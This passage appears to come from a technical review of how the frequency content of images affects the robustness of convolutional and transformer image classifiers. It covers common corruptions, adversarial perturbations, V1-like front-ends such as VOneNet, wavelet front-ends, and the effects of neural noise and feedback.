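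The ImageNet tests used $v=15.7$, which typically changes brightness by about 7% of its range. A standard ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves of this size pushed its accuracy below 30%. Training with Gaussian noise made it more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. With noise confined to a very narrow band of low frequencies, the standard CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained adversarially or with Gaussian noise.

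A heat map can miss weaknesses. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) points out that random signs leave out waves aligned across the three colour channels. One CIFAR-10 network looked fairly robust when tested with random signs, but had error rates of 80% on aligned high-frequency waves half the size of those Yin and colleagues used.

The map measures the harm from adding energy at a frequency, so it doesn't directly measure the harm from blur, which removes energy. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered images, so those networks' accuracy doesn't show whether a network trained on unfiltered images can classify images using one frequency band alone.

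Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency Information*, trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where it reached 95% accuracy. It scored 16% on strongly blurred copies of the test images and 14% on copies with mostly edges left, not far above chance. Adding filtered images to the training set raised these scores to 83% and 85%, so the filtered images still contained enough information to classify most of them. The network trained only on ordinary images needed both low and high frequencies, rather than relying mainly on fine detail.

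### Where the corruptions put their energy

To find the frequencies that a corruption $C$ disturbs, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They summarised each corruption by its share of high-frequency energy,

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, used the same kind of analysis to sort the 15 standard types and four extra ones:

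| Main frequencies | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Low | Brightness, contrast, fog, frost |
| Middle | Defocus, Gaussian, glass, motion and zoom blur; snow |
| High | Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise |
| Mixed | Elastic stretching, JPEG compression, pixelation, saturation, spatter |

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* classes Gaussian blur as a high-frequency distortion, but it could also be classed as low-frequency. Blur removes the largest fraction of amplitude at the highest frequencies, where photographs have little amplitude. If amplitude falls as $1/f$ with frequency $f$, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels changes the image most at about $0.25/\sigma$ cycles per pixel, which is 23 cycles across a 224-pixel image when $\sigma=2.5$.

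Lowering the contrast shrinks every wave in the image by the same factor, so the difference between the original and the low-contrast image has the same mostly low-frequency spectrum as the original. In the worked example, halving the contrast cuts the signal power to a quarter after both filters, so the calculation gives no reason to expect low contrast to hurt one filter more than the other.

For distortions that add something to the image, signal processing has a standard answer to the question of which frequencies to trust. If $S(f)$ is the power of the image and $N(f)$ that of the disturbance, the linear filter that best recovers the image (the Wiener filter) has the gain

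$$W(f)=\frac{S(f)}{S(f)+N(f)}.$$

With $S\propto 1/f^2$ and white noise, the gain falls as frequency rises, so the best filter is low-pass. If the noise is concentrated at low frequencies, for example with $N\propto 1/f^4$, the gain rises with frequency and the best filter is high-pass. No fixed set of gains is best for both, so a network would have to use compromise gains or adjust its processing to each distortion.

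### Gains on noise, losses on fog

Yin and colleagues compared differently trained networks on each corruption. For CIFAR-10 they used a Wide ResNet, and for ImageNet a ResNet-50. Two of the ImageNet networks had a fixed filter in front. The low-pass filter kept frequencies up to about 22 cycles per image, while the high-pass filter removed only one row and one column of the spectrum, including the image's average brightness. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities:

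| Test images | CIFAR-10: standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | ImageNet: standard | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 76 | 74 | 71 | 75 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 43 | 68 | 49 | 38 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 42 | 68 | 47 | 37 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 42 | 52 | 60 | 35 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 50 | 53 | 58 | 44 |
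| JPEG | 80 | 91 | 85 | 66 | 70 | 57 | 64 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 57 | 47 | 40 | 65 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 44 | 36 | 35 | 49 |
| All corruptions tested | 77 | 83 | 81 | 51 | 57 | 52 | 48 |

Noise training and adversarial training greatly improved performance on noise and glass blur but worsened it on fog and contrast. The gains from noise training are partly expected because shot and impulse noise resemble the noise used in training. The fixed filters are better evidence that frequency matters, because they change what the network receives without showing it any corruption. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter improved performance on noise and blur and worsened it on fog and contrast, while the high-pass filter did the reverse.

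However, the high-pass filter removed so little that its benefit in fog may come from discarding average brightness rather than from greater use of fine detail. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy in fog from 90% to 88%. Results for JPEG compression also differ between datasets, since the low-pass filter lowered accuracy by nine points on ImageNet but raised it by four on CIFAR-10.

Training a network on noise that matches a corruption's spectrum isn't enough to make it robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched fog's. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore than high ones because so much of a photograph's content is there. The noise also lacked fog's structure, since real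 fog washes out the object as well as adding a pattern.

The losses on fog and contrast are avoidable. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on noise, fog and contrast, even without its brightness and contrast transformations. Zhang and colleagues added noise to only a patch of each image, which raised a transformer's accuracy from 22% to 49% on Gaussian noise and from 38% to 40% on fog.

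### What an average hides

On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy by 6.5 points over the 12 corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested. Almost all of the gain came from the three types of noise. Accuracy on the other nine corruptions rose by only 0.3 points on average, because losses on fog, contrast and brightness nearly cancelled the gains on glass blur and the rest.

The standard benchmark has three types of noise and four of blur, but only four types that Zhang and colleagues class as low-frequency. A plain average therefore tends to favor networks that rely on low frequencies. A benchmark with more types of fog and lighting distortion could rank the same networks differently.

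Different ways of averaging can even lead to opposite conclusions about robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but the mean corruption error got worse, rising from 100 to 108. Yin and colleagues calculated this score relative to the standard network instead of AlexNet. The standard network had an error rate of only 10% in fog, so the adversarially trained network's 27% counted as 2.7 times the baseline. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors on noise, but the standard network's error rates there were high, so the ratios changed less.

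Averaging over severities can also hide a reversal. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained to rely on edges held up better than its baseline under mild pixelation but worse under severe pixelation, which breaks up the outlines. A small change in the average can hide a larger benefit against a particular distortion. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), encouraging a ResNet-18 to use low frequencies raised its average on corrupted CIFAR-10 images only from 68.3% to 68.6%, although the method was particularly effective against blur.

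### Adversarial perturbations follow the network

An attacker can target the frequencies to which a particular network is most sensitive. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations against a standard CIFAR-10 network contained much more high-frequency energy than natural images, while those against an adversarially trained network had shifted towards low frequencies. The researchers warned that removing high frequencies from the input would not make a network safe, because an attacker could find errors at low frequencies instead.

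Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the pattern also depends on the dataset. They restricted the attack itself to chosen frequencies. At each step, an attack calculates the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the pixel changes that raise the loss fastest. Their version takes the cosine transform $D$ of the gradient, keeps only the frequencies selected by a mask $M$, and transforms the result back:

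$$\delta_M=\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(D^{-1}(M\odot D(\nabla_x L))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each pixel's change. Taking the sign leaks some energy into higher frequencies, so the restriction is imperfect.

High-frequency attacks were the most successful against a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but after adversarial training, low-frequency attacks were the most successful. On ImageNet and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 categories, the standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the whole spectrum. The difference between datasets remained when Maiya and colleagues used VGG-16 or shrank the larger images, so neither the architecture nor the image size explains it.

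In another experiment supporting the same conclusion, the researchers deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images and tested on normal ones. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Evidence from CIFAR-10 alone can therefore exaggerate how much networks in general depend on fine detail.

Maiya and colleagues also dispute what they read as a general claim by Yin and colleagues that training on low-frequency perturbations gives no robustness to them. In their own experiments, networks trained against attacks in one frequency band resisted attacks in that band, and this held for the lowest band too. The two results are compatible, because the network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise became more robust to low-frequency waves but failed to handle fog.

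Later studies mostly agree that the frequencies an attack perturbs depend on the network and the data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 networks were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, while Tiny ImageNet networks were vulnerable mainly at low ones. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations against a standard ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency energy than those against a standard CIFAR-10 model.

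Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, emphasize architecture more. They low-pass filtered attacked images and gradually restored the higher frequencies. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. For transformers, the attack already had an effect at low and middle frequencies. They report the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet, which seems to conflict with the result of Maiya and colleagues. Filtering an attacked image removes parts of the object along with parts of the perturbation, so restricting the attack's frequencies from the start is the cleaner test of which frequencies a network is vulnerable to.

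### Accuracy by corruption in 2025 and 2026

Small networks trained on clean images are still fragile. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a ResNet-18 scores 69.2% on ImageNet but 32.9% on ImageNet-C. Large models trained on far more images lose less accuracy, and different distortions cause the losses. The table combines results from *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026), *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and Zhang and colleagues. Meta's DINOv2 transformers learn from unlabelled images, and OpenAI's CLIP learned from images paired with text.

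| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small DINOv2, 100 ImageNet classes | CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Patel and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| Clean | 86.3 | 78.6 | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.4 | 32.1 | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| Defocus blur | 75.3 | 42.0 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 52.3 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 82.9 |
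| Frost | 71.3 | 43.8 | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 47.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Contrast | 64.1 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 86.4 |

Results can be compared safely only within a column. Liu and colleagues chose distortion strengths typical of everyday image editing, so their small losses don't show that the benchmark is solved. In their tests, for example, the largest DINOv2 model lost 0.2 points when contrast was changed, while *NEO* (2025) reports accuracies of 16.0% for a small vision transformer and 39.7% for a large one on ImageNet-C's low-contrast images. The same two models scored 46.3% and 62.6% in fog.

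Noise and glass blur are among the most damaging corruptions for the two small networks, as one would expect of networks that depend on fine detail. Blur and frost hurt the two large models most, while noise, fog and contrast hurt them little. Frequency alone doesn't explain this pattern, because frost and fog are both low-frequency. Frost and blur may do more harm because they hide or remove parts of the object, whereas mild noise and fog leave most of the information in place.

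Patel and colleagues gave ResNets a second pathway that starts with fixed filters for oriented edges. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy in fog fell from 75.6% to 72.0%, even though such filters discard average brightness and gradual shading, which should help in fog. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 62.4% to 73.0%, possibly because the pathway smooths the edge responses after the first filters. The pathway also replaced the ResNet's last stage, so the edge filters may not have caused either change.

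*Frequency Regularization* (2025) describes a network trained with a penalty on large weights, which pushed it towards low frequencies. The network was more robust than its baseline to low resolution, as expected, but lost accuracy faster under Gaussian noise. The paper suggests that the penalty removed redundant features that the baseline could still use. A preference for low frequencies therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to noise, even though noise is the distortion for which the two-filter calculation most clearly favours that preference.

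## Do filters modelled on visual cortex make networks more robust?

A V1-like front-end helps separate the effect of the filters from that of the training images. Researchers use measurements from V1 to fix the network's first stage, then train only the layers after it. If the usual mix of learned filters makes networks fragile, a network with V1's mix should lose less accuracy on distorted images.

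*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known front-end of this kind, the VOneBlock. On ImageNet, a network that starts with a VOneBlock, called a VOneNet, resisted weak adversarial attacks far better than a standard network but was only slightly more accurate on images with common corruptions. Most of the resistance to attacks depended on random noise that the VOneBlock adds to its responses, so the filters and the noise need to be tested separately.

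### How a VOneNet processes an image

The VOneBlock replaces the first block of an existing network, such as ResNet-50. An image passes through four stages:

1. **Gabor filters.** The block has 512 fixed filters of 25×25 pixels, each of which looks at one colour channel. A program draws each filter's orientation and preferred frequency $f$ from the distributions that De Valois and colleagues measured in macaques, and its shape numbers $n_x$ and $n_y$ from Ringach's recordings. The phase is random.
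2. **Simple and complex cells.** Half of the channels act as simple cells, which replace negative filter responses with zero. The other half act as complex cells, which combine two filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees.
3. **Noise.** Each unit adds random noise to its response, during both training and testing.
4. **The trainable network.** A layer of 1×1 filters compresses the 512 channels to the number that the original network expects, which is 64 for ResNet-50. This layer and all later ones learn from labelled images in the usual way.

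If $g_\phi$ is the response of a Gabor filter with phase $\phi$, the outputs of the two cell types are

$$s=\max(0,\,g_\phi),\qquad c=\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(g_\phi^2+g_{\phi+90^\circ}^2\big)}.$$

As a grating slides across the receptive field, $g_\phi$ varies as a cosine and $g_{\phi+90^\circ}$ as a sine. Their squares sum to a constant, so the complex cell responds equally wherever the bars are.

The noise imitates the variability of real neurons. When a monkey sees the same image repeatedly, the variance of a V1 cell's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match average spike counts over 25 milliseconds, and then replaced each response $r$ with

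$$\tilde r=r+\sqrt{r}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn independently for every unit. The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, for which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57. A typical unit is therefore noisier than its signal is strong, and later layers have to combine many units to recover the image.

The researchers converted V1's frequencies into pixels by assuming that an image spans 8 degrees of visual angle, compared with 6.4 degrees in Kong's comparison. They left out frequencies above 5.6 cycles per degree (45 cycles per image) because the images' resolution was limited. About an eighth of the foveal cells in Kong's table prefer higher frequencies, so the front-end captures slightly less fine detail than V1.

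### Results by type of distortion

The table gives accuracies in per cent for a standard ResNet-50, the full VOneNet and two altered versions of VOneNet, each trained from scratch. One altered version has no noise, and the other has only filters that prefer less than 2 cycles per degree, or 16 cycles per image. The altered versions' accuracies are the full VOneNet's scores plus the differences that Dapello and colleagues report.

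| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | VOneNet | VOneNet without noise | VOneNet without high-frequency filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.6 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 67.0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 16.4 | 51.1 | 20.5 | 47.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 38.8 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 | 30.2 | 47.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.8 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
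| Snow | 30.1 | 25.2 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 | 42.1 | 20.6 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
| JPEG | 55.1 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

The full VOneNet gained only 1.2 points on common corruptions, mostly from pixelation. Over the other 14 types, the average rose by less than 0.2 points. It did better on noise, glass blur and JPEG compression but lost more than 10 points each on fog and low contrast.

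The gain against attacks was much larger. The score is an average over six attacks, with two strengths for each of three measures of perturbation size. All six are weak. The stronger of the two that limit the change to each pixel allows a change of 1/255 of the brightness range, which people can hardly see. Under that attack, the VOneNet classified about 30% of images correctly, while the standard network classified about 1% correctly. At four times that strength, the VOneNet's accuracy also fell nearly to chance.

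Random noise can make a network look more robust than it is, because an attacker who measures the gradient only once gets a noisy estimate. Dapello and colleagues therefore averaged ten measurements at every step of the attack. In a further check on 500 images, averaging up to 128 measurements lowered the VOneNet's accuracy only from 29% to 26%, so its resistance to weak attacks seems to be real.

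The VOneNet also compares well with networks trained specifically for robustness. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 52.3% under the same attacks but only 32.3% on corruptions and 62.4% on clean images. A network trained with adversarially chosen noise and altered textures scored 52.6% on corruptions, far above the VOneNet, but only 17.3% under the attacks.

### The filters' share and the noise's share

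Without noise, the front-end raised accuracy under attack by 4 points and accuracy on corruptions by nearly 3, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3. Adding the noise raised accuracy under attack by another 31 points, but lowered accuracy on corruptions by 1.5 points and on clean images by a further 2.6. The average gain on corruptions therefore came entirely from the filters and cell types. The noise provided most of the resistance to attacks and caused about two thirds of the loss on clean images.

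When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, however, they got less than half of the VOneNet's overall improvement on attacks and corruptions. The V1 filters alone contribute about a fifth, so a substantial part of the improvement appears only when a network has both the filters and the noise.

The noise also has a lasting effect on what the later layers learn, so its benefit does not come only from disrupting the attack. A VOneNet trained with noise kept more than half of its gain in adversarial robustness when the noise was switched off during both the attack and the test.

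Noise also explains most of the VOneNet's weakness in fog. Without noise, its accuracy in fog was only 1.5 points below that of the standard network, and its accuracy at low contrast was almost the same. The V1 filters' loss of fine detail, which the earlier results from low-pass filters would suggest as the cause, can therefore explain only a small part of the weakness. Noise probably does more harm in fog and at low contrast because both weaken the units' responses. The ratio of a response $r$ to its noise is $r/\sqrt r=\sqrt r$, so a response a quarter as strong has half the signal-to-noise ratio. Dapello and colleagues did not test this explanation.

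Their experiments with different filters test more directly whether high-frequency filters make networks fragile. Replacing the filters above 2 cycles per degree with more low-frequency ones improved accuracy on every type of noise and blur, but lowered it by another 9.5 points in fog and by 4.7 points on clean images. High-frequency filters therefore make this network more fragile to noise and blur but less fragile to fog, much as the two-filter calculation predicts.

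Removing the high-frequency filters lowered accuracy under adversarial attack by 3.8 points. An increase had seemed more likely, because perturbations against standard networks often contain a lot of fine detail. Removing the filters below 2 cycles per degree instead had little effect on any of the scores. This may be because a Gabor filter with only one or two stripes also responds to frequencies well below its preferred frequency, so the remaining filters still pass the coarse structure of the image.

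A version with only complex cells lost 4.8 points on corruptions, with losses on all 15 types. A version with only simple cells lost 4.5 points under attack but improved slightly on corruptions and clean images. Simple cells preserve the position of bright and dark bars, which complex cells discard, and the network evidently needs that information when the image is distorted.

Dapello and colleagues had started from a correlation across 30 networks, in which those that better predicted the responses of V1 neurons were also more accurate under attack ($r=0.85$). The VOneBlock predicted V1 better than any of the networks with standard training. Its predictions were about equally good with and without noise, but accuracy under attack was 51.1% with noise and 20.5% without. A close match to V1's average responses therefore can't be the reason for the VOneNet's robustness to attacks.

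### Filters sampled from V1 or sampled uniformly

The VOneBlock differs from an ordinary first layer in many ways, including its larger filters, greater number of channels and complex cells. To test whether V1's particular mix of filters matters, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared two versions of the block that shared all of these features and differed only in how the Gabor parameters were drawn. They removed the noise from both versions, used a ResNet-18 as the trainable part, and trained each version four times on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide.

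In the biological version, the parameters follow the distributions found in V1. In the uniform version, each parameter is equally likely to take any value in the same range, independently of the others. The preferred frequencies in both banks run from 0.5 to 11.3 cycles per degree, if an image is assumed to span 2 degrees.

The banks differ in how common each frequency is and in how frequency correlates with shape. In V1, cells that prefer higher frequencies tend to have more stripes in their receptive fields. The biological bank therefore contains almost no filters that combine a high frequency with a small $n_x$ or a low frequency with a large $n_x$, while the uniform bank contains many of both.

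These extra filters are unusual. With $f=10$ cycles per degree and $n_x=0.1$, the envelope has a standard deviation of $n_x/f=0.01$ degrees, or a third of a pixel. Across its bars, such a filter covers little more than a single pixel, so it responds to almost every frequency the image can contain, whatever its nominal preferred frequency. With $f=0.5$ and $n_x=1.5$, the standard deviation is 96 pixels, wider than the whole image.

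These are the accuracies in per cent, with the average over all corruptions calculated from the 15 individual results:

| Test images | Standard ResNet-18 | Uniform bank | Biological bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.7 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| All 15 corruptions | 22.1 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| Shot noise | 22.6 | 24.2 | 27.2 |
| Glass blur | 19.0 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Snow | 23.2 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fog | 21.2 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
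| Contrast | 9.7 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| JPEG | 31.7 | 32.6 | 36.8 |

The uniform bank's average accuracy on corrupted images was about 2 percentage points lower than the biological bank's (8.72% in relative terms). It did worse on all 15 types of corruption and on clean images. It was no better than a standard network without a front-end. So Gabor filters, complex cells and large filters did not by themselves make this network more robust, and the gain depended on the mix of filters.

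Barbulescu and colleagues then estimated how much each group of similar filters influences the later layers. They multiplied the number of filters in the group by their average response and by the average size of the next layer's weights on them. Tiny filters with very high preferred frequencies had the most influence in the uniform bank, while larger filters tuned to middle and fairly high frequencies had the most in the biological bank. Filters of the same kind received similar weights in both networks ($r=0.75$), so the later layers did not learn to ignore the unhelpful ones.

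The biological bank's advantage could come simply from blurring the image more. Barbulescu and colleagues argue against this, noting that both banks have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and that the biological version is slightly better on clean images. The first argument is weak, because a filter's preferred frequency doesn't determine how much fine detail it passes. Average responses weakened as frequency rose in the biological bank but not in the uniform bank, so the biological network may receive less fine detail overall. Better evidence against the blurring explanation is that the biological bank also did slightly better in fog and at low contrast, where a low-pass filter usually does worse.

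The title claims that matching V1 is necessary, but comparing two filter banks cannot establish that. The experiment changes both the distribution of each parameter and the link between frequency and shape. Testing a bank with V1's frequencies but randomly assigned shapes would separate the two effects. A bank that only avoided the extreme combinations might also do as well as one sampled from monkey data. The effect was smaller in the original tests by Dapello and colleagues, which used full-size ImageNet photographs and kept the noise on. There, a uniform bank lowered corruption accuracy by 1.1 points, a relative drop of about 3%.

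### Other fixed front-ends

The largest reported gains from fixed Gabor filters come from Evans, Malhotra and Bowers, who had earlier planted single pixels in CIFAR-10 images. In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (2022), they found that fixed banks of these filters raised accuracy by about 20 to 35% on new out-of-distribution test sets. That is far more than the VOneNet gained on the standard corruptions, but the test sets differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which front-end is better.

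The VOneBlock leaves out the retina and the LGN, which process the image before it reaches V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added them as another fixed block, which works in three steps. It starts by adapting to the local brightness:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x},$$

where $\bar x$ is a weighted average of the pixels around $x$. Doubling the brightness of the whole image doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same.

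Next, the block applies filters that subtract a broad Gaussian from a narrow one. These imitate retinal cells, which respond to a spot of light and are inhibited by light around it. Three channels compare colours, such as red in the centre with green around it, and a fourth ignores colour. Finally, the fourth channel divides each response by a measure of local contrast, which strengthens faint patterns relative to strong ones.

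The researchers tested this retinal block alone, the V1 block alone, and the two in sequence, a combination they call EVNet. None of the versions had noise. The table shows accuracies on Tiny ImageNet in per cent, with corruption averages calculated from the individual results:

| Front-end | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | VGG16, clean | VGG16, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 22.0 | 45.1 | 16.8 |
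| V1 block | 57.4 | 24.3 | 43.1 | 17.3 |
| Retinal block | 57.6 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 19.1 |
| Both (EVNet) | 55.7 | 26.0 | 43.6 | 20.4 |

With ResNet-18, EVNet improved accuracy on corrupted images by about 4 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms, but still misclassified about three quarters of them. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.3 points. The V1 block barely helped VGG16, so its benefit depends a good deal on the network that follows it.

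The retinal block did at least as well as the V1 block with both networks, although it has no oriented filters. When Piper and colleagues showed gratings to the V1 units, the units' average preferred frequency fell only from 2.97 to 2.85 cycles per degree when the retinal block came first, so a shift towards low frequencies can't explain much of the extra robustness. The retinal block's adjustment to local brightness and contrast is a more likely cause, but the researchers did not test its parts separately.

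### The wavelet challenge

*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) reports that generic filters did better than the V1-like filters of the VOneBlock. This is evidence against the idea that the benefit of a V1-like front-end comes from V1's particular filters. The study replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed sequence of signal-processing operations that uses no measurements from animals. The transform filters an image with wavelets, which are short wave patterns at several scales and orientations. It then keeps only the strength of each response, averages it over a small area, and applies the same procedure to the strengths themselves.

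Su and Kempe trained small three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. This is a common setting for CIFAR-10, but eight times the strongest limit in the original VOneNet tests. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Fixed first stage | Noise | Clean | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters | V1-like | 58.7 | 9.5 |
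| V1 filters | Equal for all units (s.d. 0.2) | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| V1 filters | None | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| Random filters | V1-like | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| Wavelets | Equal for all units (s.d. 0.1) | 56.3 | 20.7 |
| Wavelets | Equal for all units (s.d. 0.2) | 46.1 | 24.8 |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| None (adversarially trained network) | None | 58.1 | 31.5 |

The V1 front-end kept some accuracy under attack, but no more than guessing among ten classes would give. The wavelets with mild noise were about twice as accurate under attack and similarly accurate on clean images. Adversarial training did better than either.

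Su and Kempe also used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks meant to catch defences that only look robust. Strangely, the noisy networks did better against it than against the simpler attack. The V1 network, for example, had an accuracy of 27.6% under AutoAttack and 9.5% under the simpler attack. A network's real robustness can't exceed its accuracy under the most successful attack, so the lower figures are more reliable.

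The results confirm that neither filters nor noise is enough alone. Without noise, all the fixed front-ends had almost no robustness, and random filters with V1-like noise were no better. The results also show that a network doesn't need V1's distribution of filters to benefit from noise. They don't show that any filter will work, because wavelets resemble V1's filters. Both are localised and oriented, and measuring the strength of a wavelet's response without its phase is essentially what a complex cell does.

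The comparison also changes the size of the front-end's output. The V1 front-end gives the next layer 512 feature maps of 32×32 values, while the wavelets give it 243 maps of 8×8, about 34 times fewer values in total. When noise is independent in every unit, having more units lets both the network and an attacker average more of it away. This may partly explain the wavelets' advantage. It would fit Dapello and colleagues' finding that VOneNets resisted attacks best with only 64 or 128 channels, although more channels improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

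Su and Kempe's challenge is based only on adversarial attacks, where the VOneNet made its largest gain. They did not test whether wavelets would match V1 filters on noise, blur or fog.

### Different kinds of noise

The VOneNet's noise is independent from one unit to the next, whereas the fluctuations of real neurons are often correlated. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether the correlations matter. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded how a distortion changed the activity in its second layer. If $x$ is the layer's activity for a clean image and $x'$ its activity for the distorted copy, they added noise with the covariance

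$$C=a\,\mathrm{Cov}(x'-x),$$

where $a$ sets the overall strength. This noise is largest in the directions in which the distortion pushes the activity. They then froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on clean images with the noise switched on, so that the later layers would learn to ignore changes in those directions.

Under a moderately strong adversarial attack, accuracy was 54% with this structured noise and 26% with noise of the same total strength that was independent and equally strong in every unit. On images with strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with structured noise but 29% with independent noise, no better than the 30% without any noise. This matches the VOneNet, whose independent noise helped greatly against attacks but not against most kinds of blur.

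Structured noise modelled on one attack worked against other attacks, but noise modelled on one natural distortion usually did little or nothing against another. Preble and colleagues also had to distort the training images to calculate $C$, so the network had in effect been exposed to the distortion before the test. The method is therefore closer to training on a known distortion than to a general defence. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images.

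Noise can also change how much other brain-like features help. Higher visual areas send signals back to V1, but most image classifiers pass information only forwards. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback makes a network more robust. The networks had three convolutional layers with ordinary learned filters and processed each CIFAR-10 image for ten time steps. In half of them, the last layer also sent its activity back to the first. The others had more filters, so that both designs had about 1.6 million trainable weights.

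They trained each design with and without dropout, which silences each unit with a probability of one half at every training step. All four types reached about 70% accuracy on clean images, with the feedforward networks slightly ahead. On noisy images, feedback lowered the accuracy of networks trained without dropout but raised it for those trained with dropout. The networks with both feedback and dropout were the most robust to noise and to adversarial perturbations. Greco says in idw's *Brain research* (2026), a press release on the study's publication in *Patterns* in October 2026, that the team had expected feedback alone to be sufficient.

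Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout stops units from depending on one another, while feedback uses the network's provisional estimate of what the object is to stabilize the first layer's activity. Consistent with this, the first layer's combined activity resembled the feedback signal more than the incoming image signal, and dropout strengthened that resemblance.

The published version includes a control that limits what the study implies about the brain. Maier (2026) explains in *Feedback Needs Noise* that the researchers replaced dropout with Gaussian noise on the units' activity, which is closer to the noise in a VOneNet. The networks became less robust, and feedback no longer gave any advantage. Leaving dropout on during testing also lowered accuracy in every network. The benefit thus comes specifically from training with dropout, not from random variation in general.

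Both tests of robustness were also fairly easy. The image noise changed at every time step, so a network could average it over ten steps, which it can't do with a single noisy photograph. Maier points out that the researchers calculated the adversarial perturbations on a separate, smaller network, and such perturbations are usually much less effective than ones aimed at the network itself. The loss of accuracy on clean images also grew when the networks had to distinguish the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 instead of ten.

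## Does suppressing high frequencies in learned filters help?

A V1-like front-end changes the size and number of a network's filters as well as their frequencies. Researchers can test the effect of high frequencies more narrowly by keeping an ordinary network and either weakening only its high-frequency filters or preventing aliasing when its feature maps are downsampled.

### Smoothing the filters of a finished network

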